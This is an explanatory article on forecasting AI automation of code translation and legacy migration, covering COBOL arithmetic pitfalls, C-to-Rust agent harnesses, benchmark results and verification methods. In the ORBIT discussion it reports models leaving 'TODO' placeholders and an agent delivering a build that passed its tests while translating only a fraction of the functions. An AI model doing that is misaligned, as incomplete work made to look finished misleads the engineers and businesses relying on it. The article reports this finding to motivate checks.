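# How fast AI will automate code translation and legacy software migration, and how such timelines are forecast

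## What is being forecast: translation, migration and three kinds of milestone

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. Companies and governments have wanted this for about as long as they have had computers, because useful programs tend to outlast the machines and languages their authors chose. AI models now do a good part of the rewriting, and people have started to forecast when AI will do all of it. These forecasts are hard to compare, mostly because the work includes several different jobs.

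A small example helps. Suppose that a bank has a program from the 1980s that adds monthly interest to savings accounts. Its language is COBOL, which a committee of computer makers and US government agencies designed in 1959 for business record-keeping, and which still runs core systems at many banks and public agencies. The heart of the program might look like this:

```
01 ACCT-BALANCE  PIC 9(5)V99.
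01 ANNUAL-RATE   PIC V9(4).
01 INTEREST      PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE INTEREST = ACCT-BALANCE * ANNUAL-RATE / 12
ADD INTEREST TO ACCT-BALANCE
```

In COBOL, `9(5)V99` sets aside five digits before the decimal point and two after it. An account with $1,000.00 at 3.5% a year earns $2.91666… in a month. COBOL stores $2.91 because `COMPUTE` drops the extra digits unless the programmer adds `ROUNDED`. A Java version that rounds to the nearest cent would pay $2.92. Across a million such accounts, the difference is $10,000 a month.

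So the Java version can compile, run and look right, and still lack functional equivalence, which means that the new program gives the same outputs and side effects as the old one for every input that matters. Which inputs matter depends on how the program is used. For example, when a balance passes $99,999.99, the COBOL field typically loses its leading digit without any warning. If no account ever gets that large, the new program doesn't need to reproduce this bug. If some do, another program may have been restoring the digit for decades, and a translator that fixes the bug would make the accounts wrong. According to IBM's *Legacy code migration*, tracking down undocumented cases like this is the harder part of testing.

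Migration is the whole project of moving a system to a new language, version or platform. The interest program runs on a schedule every night on a mainframe, the kind of large central computer that runs most COBOL. It reads an account file in a mainframe format and writes a file that the statement-printing program uses. To migrate it, someone has to convert the data, reconnect the neighbouring programs, test everything together and choose a night to switch over. IBM's *What is COBOL modernization?* also lists security, transaction integrity and a replacement for the mainframe's supporting software. Elsewhere, IBM says that translation captures "almost none of the actual complexity". IBM sells mainframes and would like customers to keep them, so "almost none" may be an exaggeration, but the extra work it lists is real.

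A migration can also involve no translation. A bank can move its COBOL program to rented cloud machines without changing the code, which the industry calls rehosting. IBM also counts wrapping the old program in a modern interface as a migration strategy, though the program stays where it was. The number of finished migrations therefore overstates how much COBOL has been replaced.

The interest program belongs to a legacy system, meaning software still in use that is hard to staff or maintain because of its language, platform or design. Age alone doesn't make a system legacy. The manager responsible for 112,500 COBOL programs at Bank of New York Mellon told Computerworld, in *Brain drain*, that the frightening part was losing the people who knew the business behind them.

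### Four kinds of work under one name

Reports on AI and old code mix at least four jobs, and success at one says only a little about the others.

The mildest kind of migration is a version upgrade within one language, such as Java 8 to Java 17. Most lines stay as they are. The work is replacing functions the new version removed and updating outside libraries. The old tests usually still run afterwards.

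A port between modern languages, say from Python to Go, changes every line. But AI models are trained on enormous amounts of public code in both languages, and the project often has tests, though those need porting too.

Moving C or C++ to Rust has a different purpose, which is to prevent memory errors. C leaves the programmer to manage memory by hand, and mistakes can let attackers read or overwrite data. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes, unless the programmer marks a block `unsafe`, which lifts some of the checks. A mechanical translation can wrap nearly everything in `unsafe` and behave just like the original, including its security holes. Functional equivalence is therefore not enough, and where the original has a security hole, the translation should behave differently.

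Public examples are scarcer for translation from COBOL or Fortran to a modern language, the original programmers have often retired, and tests may not exist. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) explains that in older COBOL, `GO TO` statements jump anywhere and any part of a program can change any variable, so it is hard to know what a piece of code does in isolation. Fortran is used mostly for scientific computing, and its results can differ in the last decimal places from one compiler to the next, so someone must decide how close counts as equal. For the interest program, results must match to the cent.

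### How much legacy code there is

Nobody has counted. The COBOL figures are the famous ones, and they are much weaker than their popularity suggests.

By the end of the 1990s, the usual estimate of how much COBOL existed was 200 billion lines. Carr and Kizior, in *Continued Relevance of COBOL in Business and Academia*, credit it to two earlier publications; other writers credited the research firm Gartner and added that this was about 60% of all the code in the world. Cobsolete, an unsigned website openly hostile to COBOL, traces the number to a 1995 Gartner estimate that repairing two-digit years before 2000 would cost a dollar a line, or $300 billion. It says readers took this to mean that 300 billion lines of code existed, assumed that 50 to 60% was COBOL, and got 150 to 180 billion. Parts of the site are guesswork, but this explanation roughly fits the figures credited to Gartner, since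 200 billion lines at 60% implies a world total of about 330 billion. In 2013, *Academia needs more support to tackle the IT skills gap*, by the COBOL vendor Micro Focus, still gave almost the same total, with 240 billion lines of COBOL out of 310 billion lines of code, although programmers had presumably written more since the 1990s.

The popular variant of 220 billion is often attributed to Reuters, as in Polizeros' *COBOL still rules seriously* (2017), but Coding Horror's *COBOL* had already quoted it, with some disbelief, around the language's fiftieth anniversary in 2009.

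In 2022 the estimate jumped to 775–850 billion lines of COBOL. This estimate does have a known method. Micro Focus hired the research agency Vanson Bourne, which collected 1,104 responses from people who knew their organisation's COBOL. Mortimer and Airey (2024) explain in *How much COBOL is really out there?* that respondents estimated their own organisation's lines. The agency then weighted the answers by how much doubt people expressed and combined them with Micro Focus's own estimates of market size. Only 40% of respondents were very confident in their figure. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) explains that Micro Focus saw a chance to "own" the COBOL space by updating the number. IT Jungle (2022) compared the result with earlier estimates of 200 to 300 billion lines. The increase is due far more to the new method than to new code.

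Counts from single organisations are a better guide. Bank of New York Mellon had 343 million lines of COBOL in 2012, and the US Social Security Administration had about 60 million in 2014. A total of 800 billion lines would equal about 2,300 times the bank's count. Most users have far less code than the bank. In Carr and Kizior's survey of late 2002, nearly 30% of the organisations using COBOL had 20 million lines or more. Even if every user had 20 million, there would have to be 40,000 organisations to reach 800 billion lines, and 11,000 to reach 220 billion. The lower total is easier to believe, though this is only a plausibility check.

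The claim that COBOL handles 95% of ATM transactions has less evidence behind it. It was in print by 2009, in Enterprise Applications Consulting's *Enterprise Ball, Barbie’s Birthday and COBOL’s Enduring Legacy*, which took it from a list of what it called "unaudited numbers". The list probably came from Micro Focus, which was making very similar anniversary claims, as Silicon UK's *Cobol Heavily Used 50 Years On* reported. Increment attributes the 95% figure to companies that keep COBOL systems running. Cobsolete traces it to 1997 and a survey by Datapro, a firm that Gartner had just bought. All 421 participants used mainframes. If that is right, the original finding was that 95% of the mainframe owners who processed card payments did so on their mainframes. Cobsolete guesses that this meant 19 banks out of 20. None of these sources cites a count of ATM transactions.

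The figures also show signs of having been copied. The 2009 list says COBOL systems book 96,000 vacations a year, but in TechChannel's *Survey Says the Truth About COBOL and the World Economy* this has become 96% of all vacations. The Reuters story reprinted in Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017) reports that COBOL systems handle $3 trillion of commerce a day, while IBM gives $3 billion. Infosys says the US financial sector alone has more than 200 billion lines of COBOL.

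There is clearly a lot of COBOL, probably hundreds of billions of lines, but forecasters can't use these numbers to tell whether a tenth of it has disappeared.

### From rule-based translators to agents

COBOL was an attempt to avoid translation. A survey in 1959 found that an average data-processing installation had spent $800,000 on programs and would need another $600,000 to translate them for new hardware. A common language was supposed to eliminate that cost, but COBOL developed dialects, and people eventually needed to translate COBOL programs into other languages.

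For decades, the tools for this were rule-based. A rule-based translator parses the old program into a tree, applies a hand-written rule to each kind of statement, and prints the result in the new language. Given the interest program, a good one replaces `COMPUTE` with a call to a library that imitates COBOL arithmetic, including the way it drops digits, so the result is correct to the cent. But the Java is hard to read, and neither the bank's COBOL staff nor its Java staff can maintain it. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Weiss (2023), in *Can AI fix Wall Street's 'spaghetti code' crisis?*, that such tools turn spaghetti COBOL into spaghetti Java. Ibrahimzada (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation*, likewise finds their output often "brittle" and unlike what a programmer would write, and notes that each language pair takes a lot of engineering.

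Some large translations succeeded before language models. Weiss describes a US Air Force project that moved millions of lines of COBOL to Java in three years, finished in 2018, and saved $25 million a year in computing costs.

TransCoder, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, was the first well-known neural system for translating code. It learned to translate functions between C++, Java and Python without examples of the same function in two languages. The researchers first trained it to fill in missing pieces of code in all three languages and to repair code they had deliberately scrambled. They then used back-translation, in which the model turned a Python function into rough C++ and trained on recovering the original Python from that C++. Repeating this in every direction improved both the rough translations and the recovery of the originals. The researchers also ran many of the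 translated functions on test inputs instead of only comparing their text with a reference answer, a practice that later work has mostly kept. TransCoder translated only single functions and did not support COBOL.

General-purpose language models soon overtook specialised ones. By 2023 IBM was selling a COBOL-to-Java assistant, which Puri said could make modernization up to ten times faster, and GitHub's Copilot could explain COBOL or translate passages of it. But the models still wrote COBOL poorly. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* (Gordon-Hall, March 2024) tested models on 146 short problems adapted from a Python test. GPT-4 solved about 9% of them, compared with 67% on the Python version, and fewer than half of its COBOL programs compiled. The result probably understates what GPT-4 could have done for the bank, because the test measured writing COBOL, while translating out of it mainly requires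 reading it.

Whole codebases were a separate obstacle. Ibrahimzada found that models that handled small, self-contained examples did poorly once correctness depended on other files, libraries and existing tests. Agents are the main answer so far. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools, such as a compiler and a file system, until it judges the task done, so it can run its translation, read the error and try again. Investors reacted to one such agent in early 2026, when IBM's shares fell 13.2% in a day after the AI company Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, could speed up COBOL modernization, according to International Business Times UK's *IBM Faces Major Crisis*.

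### "AI will automate migration by 2030"

Sentences like this are common, and 2030 is a popular year, partly because a Microsoft engineer chose it as the goal for removing C and C++ from the company's code. The sentence has at least three readings, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

| Milestone | What has to happen by 2030 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do a defined migration task at a defined reliability | A test on systems of the stated size |
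| Use | Most new migration projects leave most of the translation to AI | A survey or audit of projects |
| Replacement | A defined share of today's legacy code is out of service | An inventory, taken twice |

On the capability reading, whether the sentence is true depends on the size of the task and the error rate that the bank will accept. It is already true if the task is the interest program alone, with good tests and a programmer to check the result. But if AI translated each of Bank of New York Mellon's 112,500 programs with a 99% chance of success, about 1,125 would come out wrong. An even chance of getting every program right would require a success rate of about 99.9994% per program, assuming that errors are independent. In practice, errors are not independent and testing catches many of them, so no bank needs the translator alone to reach that rate. The faulty translations still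 have to be found, though, and forecasters should state whether a person or the AI will find them.

The use milestone could arrive before the harder versions of the capability milestone. A translator that is wrong 1% of the time is too unreliable to run unattended, but a team that checks its output can use it very effectively and still leave most of the translation to AI. So 2030 is quite plausible for the use milestone, even if nobody would trust an unsupervised agent to migrate a bank's software.

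Replacement by 2030 looks unlikely for any large share of the code. People have predicted replacement too early before. In late 2002, 27% of the managers in Carr and Kizior's survey expected their organisation to eliminate or replace COBOL within ten years. Two decades later, 52% of the respondents in the Micro Focus survey expected their COBOL applications to last at least another decade, and 64% meant to modernize those applications rather than replace them. The respondents were COBOL users answering a COBOL vendor, so they lean towards keeping COBOL, but they would also have to approve any replacement.

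A replacement forecast also needs a starting count, which the world totals can't provide. Someone could check a forecast that starts from one agency's count, such as "half of the Social Security Administration's 60 million lines will be out of production by 2035."

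## How AI systems translate a codebase, step by step

Unlike the interest program, a whole codebase is often too large to fit into one prompt. Even when it fits, a model that has to translate everything at once tends to leave parts out. Developers therefore put the model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and limits, and has it do the work in steps.

Most recent research on AI code translation is about C to Rust, so this section uses the C program `tail` as its example. `tail` is a Unix command that prints the last lines of a file. The version in GNU Coreutils, the standard set of such commands on Linux, has 14,423 lines of C and 266 functions, including the shared code it needs.

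### From source files to a working program

The first step is to map the code's dependencies. An ordinary parser, without AI, reads the source files and produces a graph of which functions call which others, and often which data types and global variables they use. The parser processes every line, so it doesn't skip functions, but it can miss connections made only when the program runs. For example, C code can call a function through a stored address, and a COBOL program can take the name of the next program to call from a data field.

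Many systems then try to work out what the code does. From the code and any comments and manuals, they produce a written description, such as a summary of each function or a list of business rules ("closed accounts earn no interest"). *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that fluent summaries of COBOL can get the business logic completely wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the code has no way to notice. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*, the manual for one such tool, tells users to check the rules with the people who own the business process.

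The harness uses the graph to choose the order and size of the pieces. It usually starts with functions that call no others, so that the functions a caller needs already exist in Rust when the model translates it. If functions call each other in a circle, no such order exists, so *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole circle as one piece. Small pieces are easier to translate and check, but they give the model less of the surrounding code. Some problems can't be solved within one piece, such as a global variable that functions in many files read and change.

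For each piece, the model gets the C code, the relevant data types, and the names, inputs and outputs of the Rust functions it can call. It returns Rust code that may call functions that don't exist or behave slightly differently from the original. It may also fail to write the code at all. Farrukh and colleagues found that some open-weight models, when told to replace a placeholder with working code, replaced it with a "TODO" comment instead. Their harness now searches every new function for placeholders and TODO comments before accepting it.

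If the new code doesn't compile, the harness passes the compiler's errors to the model, which tries again. This loop works well because the errors are specific and arrive within seconds or minutes. It also helps models write COBOL. *COBOLAssist* (2026) reports that more programs compiled with this kind of feedback for all five models tested. Some functions never compile, so harnesses limit the number of attempts. Compiling also doesn't check whether `tail` prints the right lines, so the better systems run tests too and send the failures back to the model.

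The last step is to join pieces that compile separately into a program that builds and runs. Many earlier systems failed at this step. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, EvoC2Rust, on seven Coreutils programs. About 60% of the translated functions compiled, but none of the programs did. One mismatched type between two files is enough to stop a build, so a count of finished functions can make a project look much closer to done than it is.

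### Four designs

Current systems differ mostly in which part of the process they focus on. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specifically for this kind of translation. ENCRUST starts from a crude but working translation and improves it function by function. ORBIT divides the work among several agents. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026), agents document the old code and plan the new program from that documentation.

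Two rows of the table use C2Rust as the baseline. It is a rule-based translator whose output usually behaves like the original C code but is almost entirely `unsafe` Rust.

| Design | Test set | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided, with a trained model (Feng and colleagues) | 145 tasks from C repositories | Best earlier method: 37.9% of tasks compile, 26.2% give correct output | 60.7% compile, 43.5% give correct output |
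| Scaffold improved piece by piece (Sim and colleagues) | 15 programs, 197,706 lines in total | C2Rust: all tests pass, 138,169 `unsafe` lines | All tests pass, 85,914 `unsafe` lines |
| Coordinated agents (Farrukh and colleagues) | 24 programs, median 1,354 lines | C2Rust: 15 compile, 5 pass their tests | 24 compile, 22 pass their tests |
| Translation from documentation (Le-Anh and colleagues) | 8 repositories of 11,000 to 84,000 lines | Claude Code: all compile, 79.85% of tests pass | All compile, 95.17% of tests pass |

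The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the programs, models and grading all differ. For example, C2Rust itself passed every test on ENCRUST's programs but failed on most of ORBIT's.

Feng and colleagues' system, DepTrans, works through the C functions in dependency order. For each one it looks up the Rust counterparts of whatever the C function uses and puts them in the prompt. The model has first learned from 82,500 examples of translating code, spotting errors and repairing them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several translations of the same code and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. The score is:

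```
1 / (1 + number of compiler errors) + share of unit tests passed
```

A perfect translation scores 2, and one that fails with three compiler errors scores 0.25. For code too entangled to run separately, the second term measures similarity to a human-written Rust version, so it rewards resemblance rather than correct behaviour. The training let a model with 7 billion parameters slightly outperform a 32-billion-parameter model without this training in the same harness, by 43.5% to 41.4%. The harness seems to matter more, since with the untrained model it already scored 15 points higher than the best earlier method. DepTrans also got 7 of 15 internal Huawei projects to build, though a program that builds may still behave wrongly.

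ENCRUST starts with a working Rust program that C2Rust generates. The harness replaces one function at a time, compiling the whole program and running all the tests after each change. If five attempts fail, it restores the old version. Callers that haven't been translated yet still use C-style pointers, so ENCRUST splits each function into a safe one that does the work and a thin wrapper that keeps the old name, converts the inputs and calls the safe one. A mechanical pass later removes most wrappers. An agent then works on problems that cross files, and it finished 790 of 1,133 such tasks.

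This method is robust, and Sim and colleagues used it successfully with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The method cut `unsafe` lines by 37.8%, compared with about 23% for C2SaferRust, an earlier tool they ran with the same model. But the tests reached only 945 of the 2,366 functions, and only 76 of the 266 in `tail`. For the other functions, passing the tests shows little more than that the code compiles.

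In ORBIT, an agent first writes a Rust skeleton with the right types and empty functions. Other agents fill in the functions, fix compiler errors, remove `unsafe` code and repair failing tests. After each agent finishes, an ordinary program checks the result. For example, if an agent reports which Rust function corresponds to a C function, the program searches for the Rust function to confirm that it exists. The results in the table come from Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model.

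Without these checks, an incomplete translation can look successful because it builds and passes its tests. When Farrukh and colleagues gave an agent the whole job at once, it delivered a program that did both, but it had translated only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases.

Le-Anh and colleagues' system, RustPrint, documents the C repository, plans the Rust modules from that documentation, and then documents the Rust version. Where the two sets of documentation differ, an agent repairs the code. RustPrint scored 93.26% on a measure of how many documented features survive, and Claude Code scored 52.52%. But RustPrint uses the same kind of score to decide what to repair, so the comparison favours it. The gap is smaller in the table's test results, which are better evidence.

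*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to C++, which is harder to translate than C because more of its behaviour is implicit, such as the clean-up code that runs automatically when an object is destroyed. The harness lists what the new program must preserve, designs the Rust project around that list, and checks the result against it. On seven general projects, its translations passed 91.9% of tests, compared with 69.5% for Claude Code. On five modules of OpenHarmony, a large operating-system codebase, the figures were 87.9% and 45.4%. Both systems ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the difference comes from the harness. A forecast based only on new models would miss improvements like this.

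*Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could translate 300 small C programs into Rust from descriptions alone, without seeing the old code. Translation from code passed 98.6% of tests. Translation from a description alone passed at most 86%, but used about a sixth as many `unsafe` blocks and read more like normal Rust. The researchers then checked each description by having the model write a C program from it and running that program on the tests. After repairs to the descriptions, the pass rate rose to 95.3%, although the same tests graded the final Rust, which probably inflates the result. Giving the model both code and description got 98.3%, with cleaner Rust than code alone, so keeping the code in the prompt looks like the obvious choice for a bank.

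### Why C to Rust is hard

A C pointer is just a memory address. If a function takes `char *name`, `name` may point to a single character, a piece of text, a buffer whose length is stored in another variable, or nothing. The declaration doesn't specify which of these it is, or what code must free the memory afterwards, so C programmers rely on conventions.

Safe Rust requires code to specify most of how its memory is owned and shared. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but while one borrower can change it, no other code may use it. A translator therefore has to work out facts that the C code doesn't state, often from how callers elsewhere in the codebase use a function.

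Text is a common source of translation errors. C stores "cat" in four bytes, because a zero byte marks the end, while a Rust string keeps the length separately and needs only three bytes for the letters. If the C program counts the zero byte in a length and the Rust version doesn't, the code can compile and then allocate a buffer that is one byte too small. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records lessons like this as rules and has one agent try to break each rule with small test programs until its exceptions are clear. This raised the rate of correct translations by 15.9% relative to the strongest AI baseline.

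Half-finished translations can also cause memory errors. Suppose a new Rust function takes ownership of a piece of text that an old C-style function is still using. When the Rust function ends, Rust frees the text, and the old function then reads freed memory. ENCRUST therefore instructs the model always to copy such data and never to own it, which is safer but adds work at run time.

Using `unsafe` makes translation easier, and C2Rust uses it almost everywhere. Removing it makes the translated code safer but creates more chances to change the program's behaviour. ORBIT reduced the average share of `unsafe` lines to about 0.1%, while ENCRUST left 62% of C2Rust's `unsafe` lines in place. But ENCRUST's programs average about 13,000 lines, roughly eight times as many as ORBIT's, so it is too early to conclude that agents have solved the problem.

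A correct translation can still be slow. In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) translated eight real C projects with C2Rust and timed 19 operations, such as compressing a file. The Rust was more than 3% slower on 12 of them, and 62.2% slower in the worst case. They found nine recurring causes, including extra checks that array accesses stay in bounds and optimizations that the compiler could apply to the C but not to the translated Rust. They then had a model rewrite the slow parts, keeping a rewrite only if the outputs stayed the same and the program got faster. On twelve other projects, this sped up 40 of 41 operations, and 18 ended up faster than the original C. Much of the lost speed can therefore be recovered, but migration plans need to allow for the extra step.

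### Why COBOL is hard

COBOL programs rarely use pointers. Their difficulties come largely from how they store data.

Business programs often store amounts as packed decimals, with two digits per byte and the sign in the last half-byte. In a seven-digit field, +1,234.56 becomes the four bytes `01 23 45 6C`, where `C` means plus. The bytes contain no decimal point, and only the field's declaration shows where it belongs. A Java program that reads the file with a wrong declaration can therefore get the wrong amount without an error message.

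COBOL also lets several fields share the same memory:

```
01 PAYMENT.
   05 PAY-DATA     PIC X(8).
   05 CARD-PART    REDEFINES PAY-DATA.
      10 CARD-ID   PIC 9(8).
   05 CHEQUE-PART  REDEFINES PAY-DATA.
      10 BRANCH    PIC 9(3).
      10 CHEQUE-NO PIC 9(5).
```

Here `CARD-ID` occupies the same eight bytes as `BRANCH` and `CHEQUE-NO` together. A change to `BRANCH` also changes the first three digits of `CARD-ID`. A natural Java version has three separate variables, so this link is lost. The link is usually unintended, but some old programs depend on it. *IRONPROOF* (2026) counts `REDEFINES` among the COBOL features with no direct counterpart in most target languages.

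A translation can introduce errors even in how the program reads a line of input. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a COBOL record with a digit, one character to ignore, and another digit. The model's C translation reads two digits with optional space between them. Both versions read "3 5" as 3 and 5, but given "345", the COBOL reads 3 and 5 while the C reads 3 and 4.

Models also have little public COBOL to train on, and they remain much better at reading it than at writing it. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on COBOL correctly translated 83.9% of test programs from COBOL to Java, but only 34.9% from Java to COBOL.

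### A worked example: one rounding rule

Suppose a bank charges a fee of 3.75% on a balance of $1,234.56:

```
1,234.56 × 0.0375 = 46.296
```

The COBOL field for the fee has two decimals, so the program drops the 6, as the interest program did with its extra digits, and charges $46.29. Now suppose the Java translation contains this line:

```
fee = balance.multiply(rate).setScale(2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP);
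```

It charges $46.30. The correct setting is `RoundingMode.DOWN`. `HALF_UP` matches what COBOL does when the programmer writes `ROUNDED`. According to Micro Focus' *The ROUNDED Phrase*, `ROUNDED` adds one to the last remaining digit if the first dropped digit is five or more.

The two versions agree when the leftover fraction is less than half a cent, and otherwise differ by exactly one cent. With varied balances, the leftovers spread out fairly evenly between zero and one cent, so about half of all accounts differ. For two million accounts:

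```
2,000,000 × 1/2 × $0.01 = $10,000 per run
```

The errors don't cancel out, because rounding half up never gives less than truncation.

A documentation step could introduce this mistake, since many people would summarize the rule as "charge 3.75%, to the nearest cent". Switching from `BigDecimal`, Java's exact decimal type, to ordinary floating-point numbers causes different errors. In Java, `0.29 * 100` gives 28.999999999999996, which truncates to 28 instead of 29. COBOL uses decimal arithmetic by default where other languages use floating point, according to Tom's Hardware.

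Truncating every result isn't safe either, because IBM's COBOL rounds the results of floating-point calculations even without `ROUNDED`. The precision of the steps inside a calculation also depends on a compiler option, according to IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision*. To reproduce the old results, the translator may need the bank's compiler settings as well as its source code.

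### How well models recover rules from COBOL

*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models on a public COBOL program that calculates Medicare payments for outpatient care. Given about 32,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 62.3% without the answer options. With 512,000 tokens of code, the scores were 94.0% and 32.0%. The lower scores are the relevant ones for migration, because migration teams don't get four possible answers to choose from. Another model graded the answers given without options, which adds some noise, but hardly enough to explain the 62-point gap at 512,000 tokens.

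Swimm, which sells a rival tool, tested how well Claude Code extracts business rules from the same 18,835-line program and from a 4,692-line hospice program. It removed the comments from the code, wrote a prompt of about 800 words and ran Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model three times on each program.

Claude Code's output mentioned 69–86% of the paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code) in the smaller program, but only 24–35% in the larger one. This is a crude measure, since a good description doesn't have to name every paragraph. But all three runs missed a 70-line paragraph that determines whether Medicare pays a claim, which is a serious gap. The number of extracted rules also ranged from 140 to 226 for identical code.

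Swimm then checked 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program and found 38 faulty ones, or about 14%. Twenty had useless descriptions (one was "Sum, move, zero"), seven had incorrect details, such as the wrong year, and eleven left out the condition that the code pays only if the number of units is above zero. On the larger program, the run that found the most rules also contained nine wrong dollar amounts, such as $1,300 for a limit of $1,288.

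Swimm gave its own product 100% for both coverage and accuracy. These scores are very weak evidence, because Swimm chose the programs, wrote the prompt and did the grading. The specific errors are more convincing, because anyone can check the rules Swimm quotes against the public COBOL. The test used a model from early 2026, and newer ones will probably do better.

Rosenbaum, Swimm's chief technology officer, argues in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* that the design of such agents is to blame, because an agent decides at each step what to read next and nothing guarantees that it visits every paragraph. This is true of an agent working alone, but a harness can fix the problem by taking the parser's list of paragraphs and making the model work through it, much as ORBIT does with C functions. The model could still drop a condition or change $1,288 to $1,300, and finding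 those errors requires running the old and new programs on the same claims and comparing the payments.

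## How a translation is checked, and what checking costs

Comparing the outputs of the old and new programs is one of several ways to check a translation. The table lists the usual methods from weakest to strongest, but the order is only rough because a method that is good at catching one kind of error can miss another completely.

| Method | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Who does most of the work |
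|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code obeys the language's rules | Almost any wrong result | The compiler |
| Existing tests | Cases that programmers once chose still work | Code that no test reaches | Programmers who port the tests |
| Generated tests | More of the code does what the test writer expects | Mistakes that the tests and the translation share | An AI model, plus someone to check the expected answers |
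| Differential testing | Old and new programs agree on the chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody tries | Engineers who get both programs running on the same data |
| Replay of production traffic | They agree on real past inputs | Events missing from the recording | Operations staff who record and restore the data |
| Parallel running | They agree in live operation | Events that don't happen during the run | Operations and business staff who explain each difference |
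| Formal proof | They agree on every input the proof covers | Wrong assumptions, and everything outside the proof | AI agents, plus experts who decide what to prove |

### Two errors and the checks that catch them

Suppose the Java version of the interest program rounds to the nearest cent and keeps the leading digit that the COBOL version drops from amounts above $99,999.99. If another program still adds that digit back, some customers will get an extra $100,000 after the switch.

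Compiling catches neither error. Existing tests catch the rounding error if one uses a suitable balance and checks the result to the cent. But old COBOL programs may have no automated tests, and even well-kept test suites miss bugs. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to open-source projects, for which the project's own tests can't tell the faulty code from the repaired code.

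An AI model can write hundreds of new tests in minutes, but each test needs an expected answer. If the model writes tests for the wrong rule, "to the nearest cent", the expected answer will be $2.92 and the faulty translation will pass. Asking another model to review the code has a similar weakness. In *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, a 2025 paper on how IBM evaluates its own translator, Froimovich, Gal and colleagues found AI judges useful but more error-prone than human experts, partly because the models often lack knowledge of mainframe software such as CICS, which runs live transactions. Butler and Finelli had warned earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that engineers can't assume separately written versions of a program fail independently. AI models trained on much the same text probably share even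 more of their mistakes.

Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so nobody has to supply expected answers. It finds the rounding error quickly because about half of all balances give a different result in the two programs. A test of ten random balances has about a one in a thousand chance of missing the error.

The missing digit is harder to find. At 3.5% a year, adding a month's interest pushes a balance past the limit only if it starts at $99,709.19 or more. Such balances make up 0.29% of the range the field can hold, so a test of 400 random balances has about a 31% chance of missing the error. A tester who tries the largest possible balance finds it on the first attempt.

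Fuzzers, which automatically generate huge numbers of inputs, are popular for checking translations. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a C-to-Rust system that first repairs compiler errors and then fuzzes both versions. It calls this "weak" equivalence checking, which is fair because the fuzzer only samples the possible inputs. The test harness also has to convert each input into a form that both languages can read, and a mistake there can create false differences or hide real ones.

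Someone also has to decide which differences in output count as errors, because two correct programs can print different timestamps or write the same records in a different order. In scientific Fortran, a loose numerical tolerance can hide a real error.

To replay production traffic, the team records real inputs and outputs and a copy of the data from before the run, then runs the new program on the same inputs and data. Real customers produce combinations that no tester would think of, such as an account opened, frozen and inherited in the same month. The team can repeat the replay after every repair. However, privacy rules may require it to disguise customers' details first, and careless disguising changes how the program behaves. For example, if the program branches on the customer's date of birth, random birthdays will send accounts down the wrong branches.

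In parallel running, both systems process the live work for weeks or months, but only the old system's results are used. This also tests things that a recording tends to leave out, such as peak load and the neighbouring programs. The new system must not send payments or letters, so engineers have to disconnect those outputs, which then go untested. Parallel running also can't go faster than the calendar. A team that finds an error in the year-end run can repair it the next day, but has to wait a year to test the repair on another live year-end.

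### The old program as an answer key

Someone testing new software has to work out the right answer to each test. Testers call this the oracle problem, and it accounts for much of the cost of testing. A migration team can avoid most of it because the old program produces an answer for any input, including undocumented cases. An agent can then translate the code, compare its output with the old program's, and repair it many times without asking anyone. This is a good reason to expect AI to automate code translation sooner than other programming work of similar size.

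It works much better for some programs than for others. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) divides COBOL work into batch and transactional. Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, so this is a vendor's view, but the distinction is useful. Batch programs read and write files on a schedule. The interest program is one, and the same input gives the same output each time. Transactional programs, such as one that approves cash withdrawals, respond to people in real time and work on a shared database.

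One of Cognition's customers, a car manufacturer, gave Devin the inputs and outputs of a 25,000-line COBOL batch workflow for customs. Devin wrote a Python version, ran it on the same inputs and fixed mismatches until the outputs agreed. Cognition says, without giving a source, that batch work makes up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. In April 2026 it considered autonomous migration of transactional systems still "out of reach".

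For example, whether the withdrawal program should pay out $200 depends on the balance at that moment, the customer's earlier withdrawals that day, and perhaps a card payment that arrives a fraction of a second earlier. To repeat the test, the team has to restore the database to its earlier state and reproduce the order in which overlapping transactions ran. Once the two systems produce different results for one withdrawal, their databases differ, so they may also produce different results for later withdrawals that the new program handles correctly.

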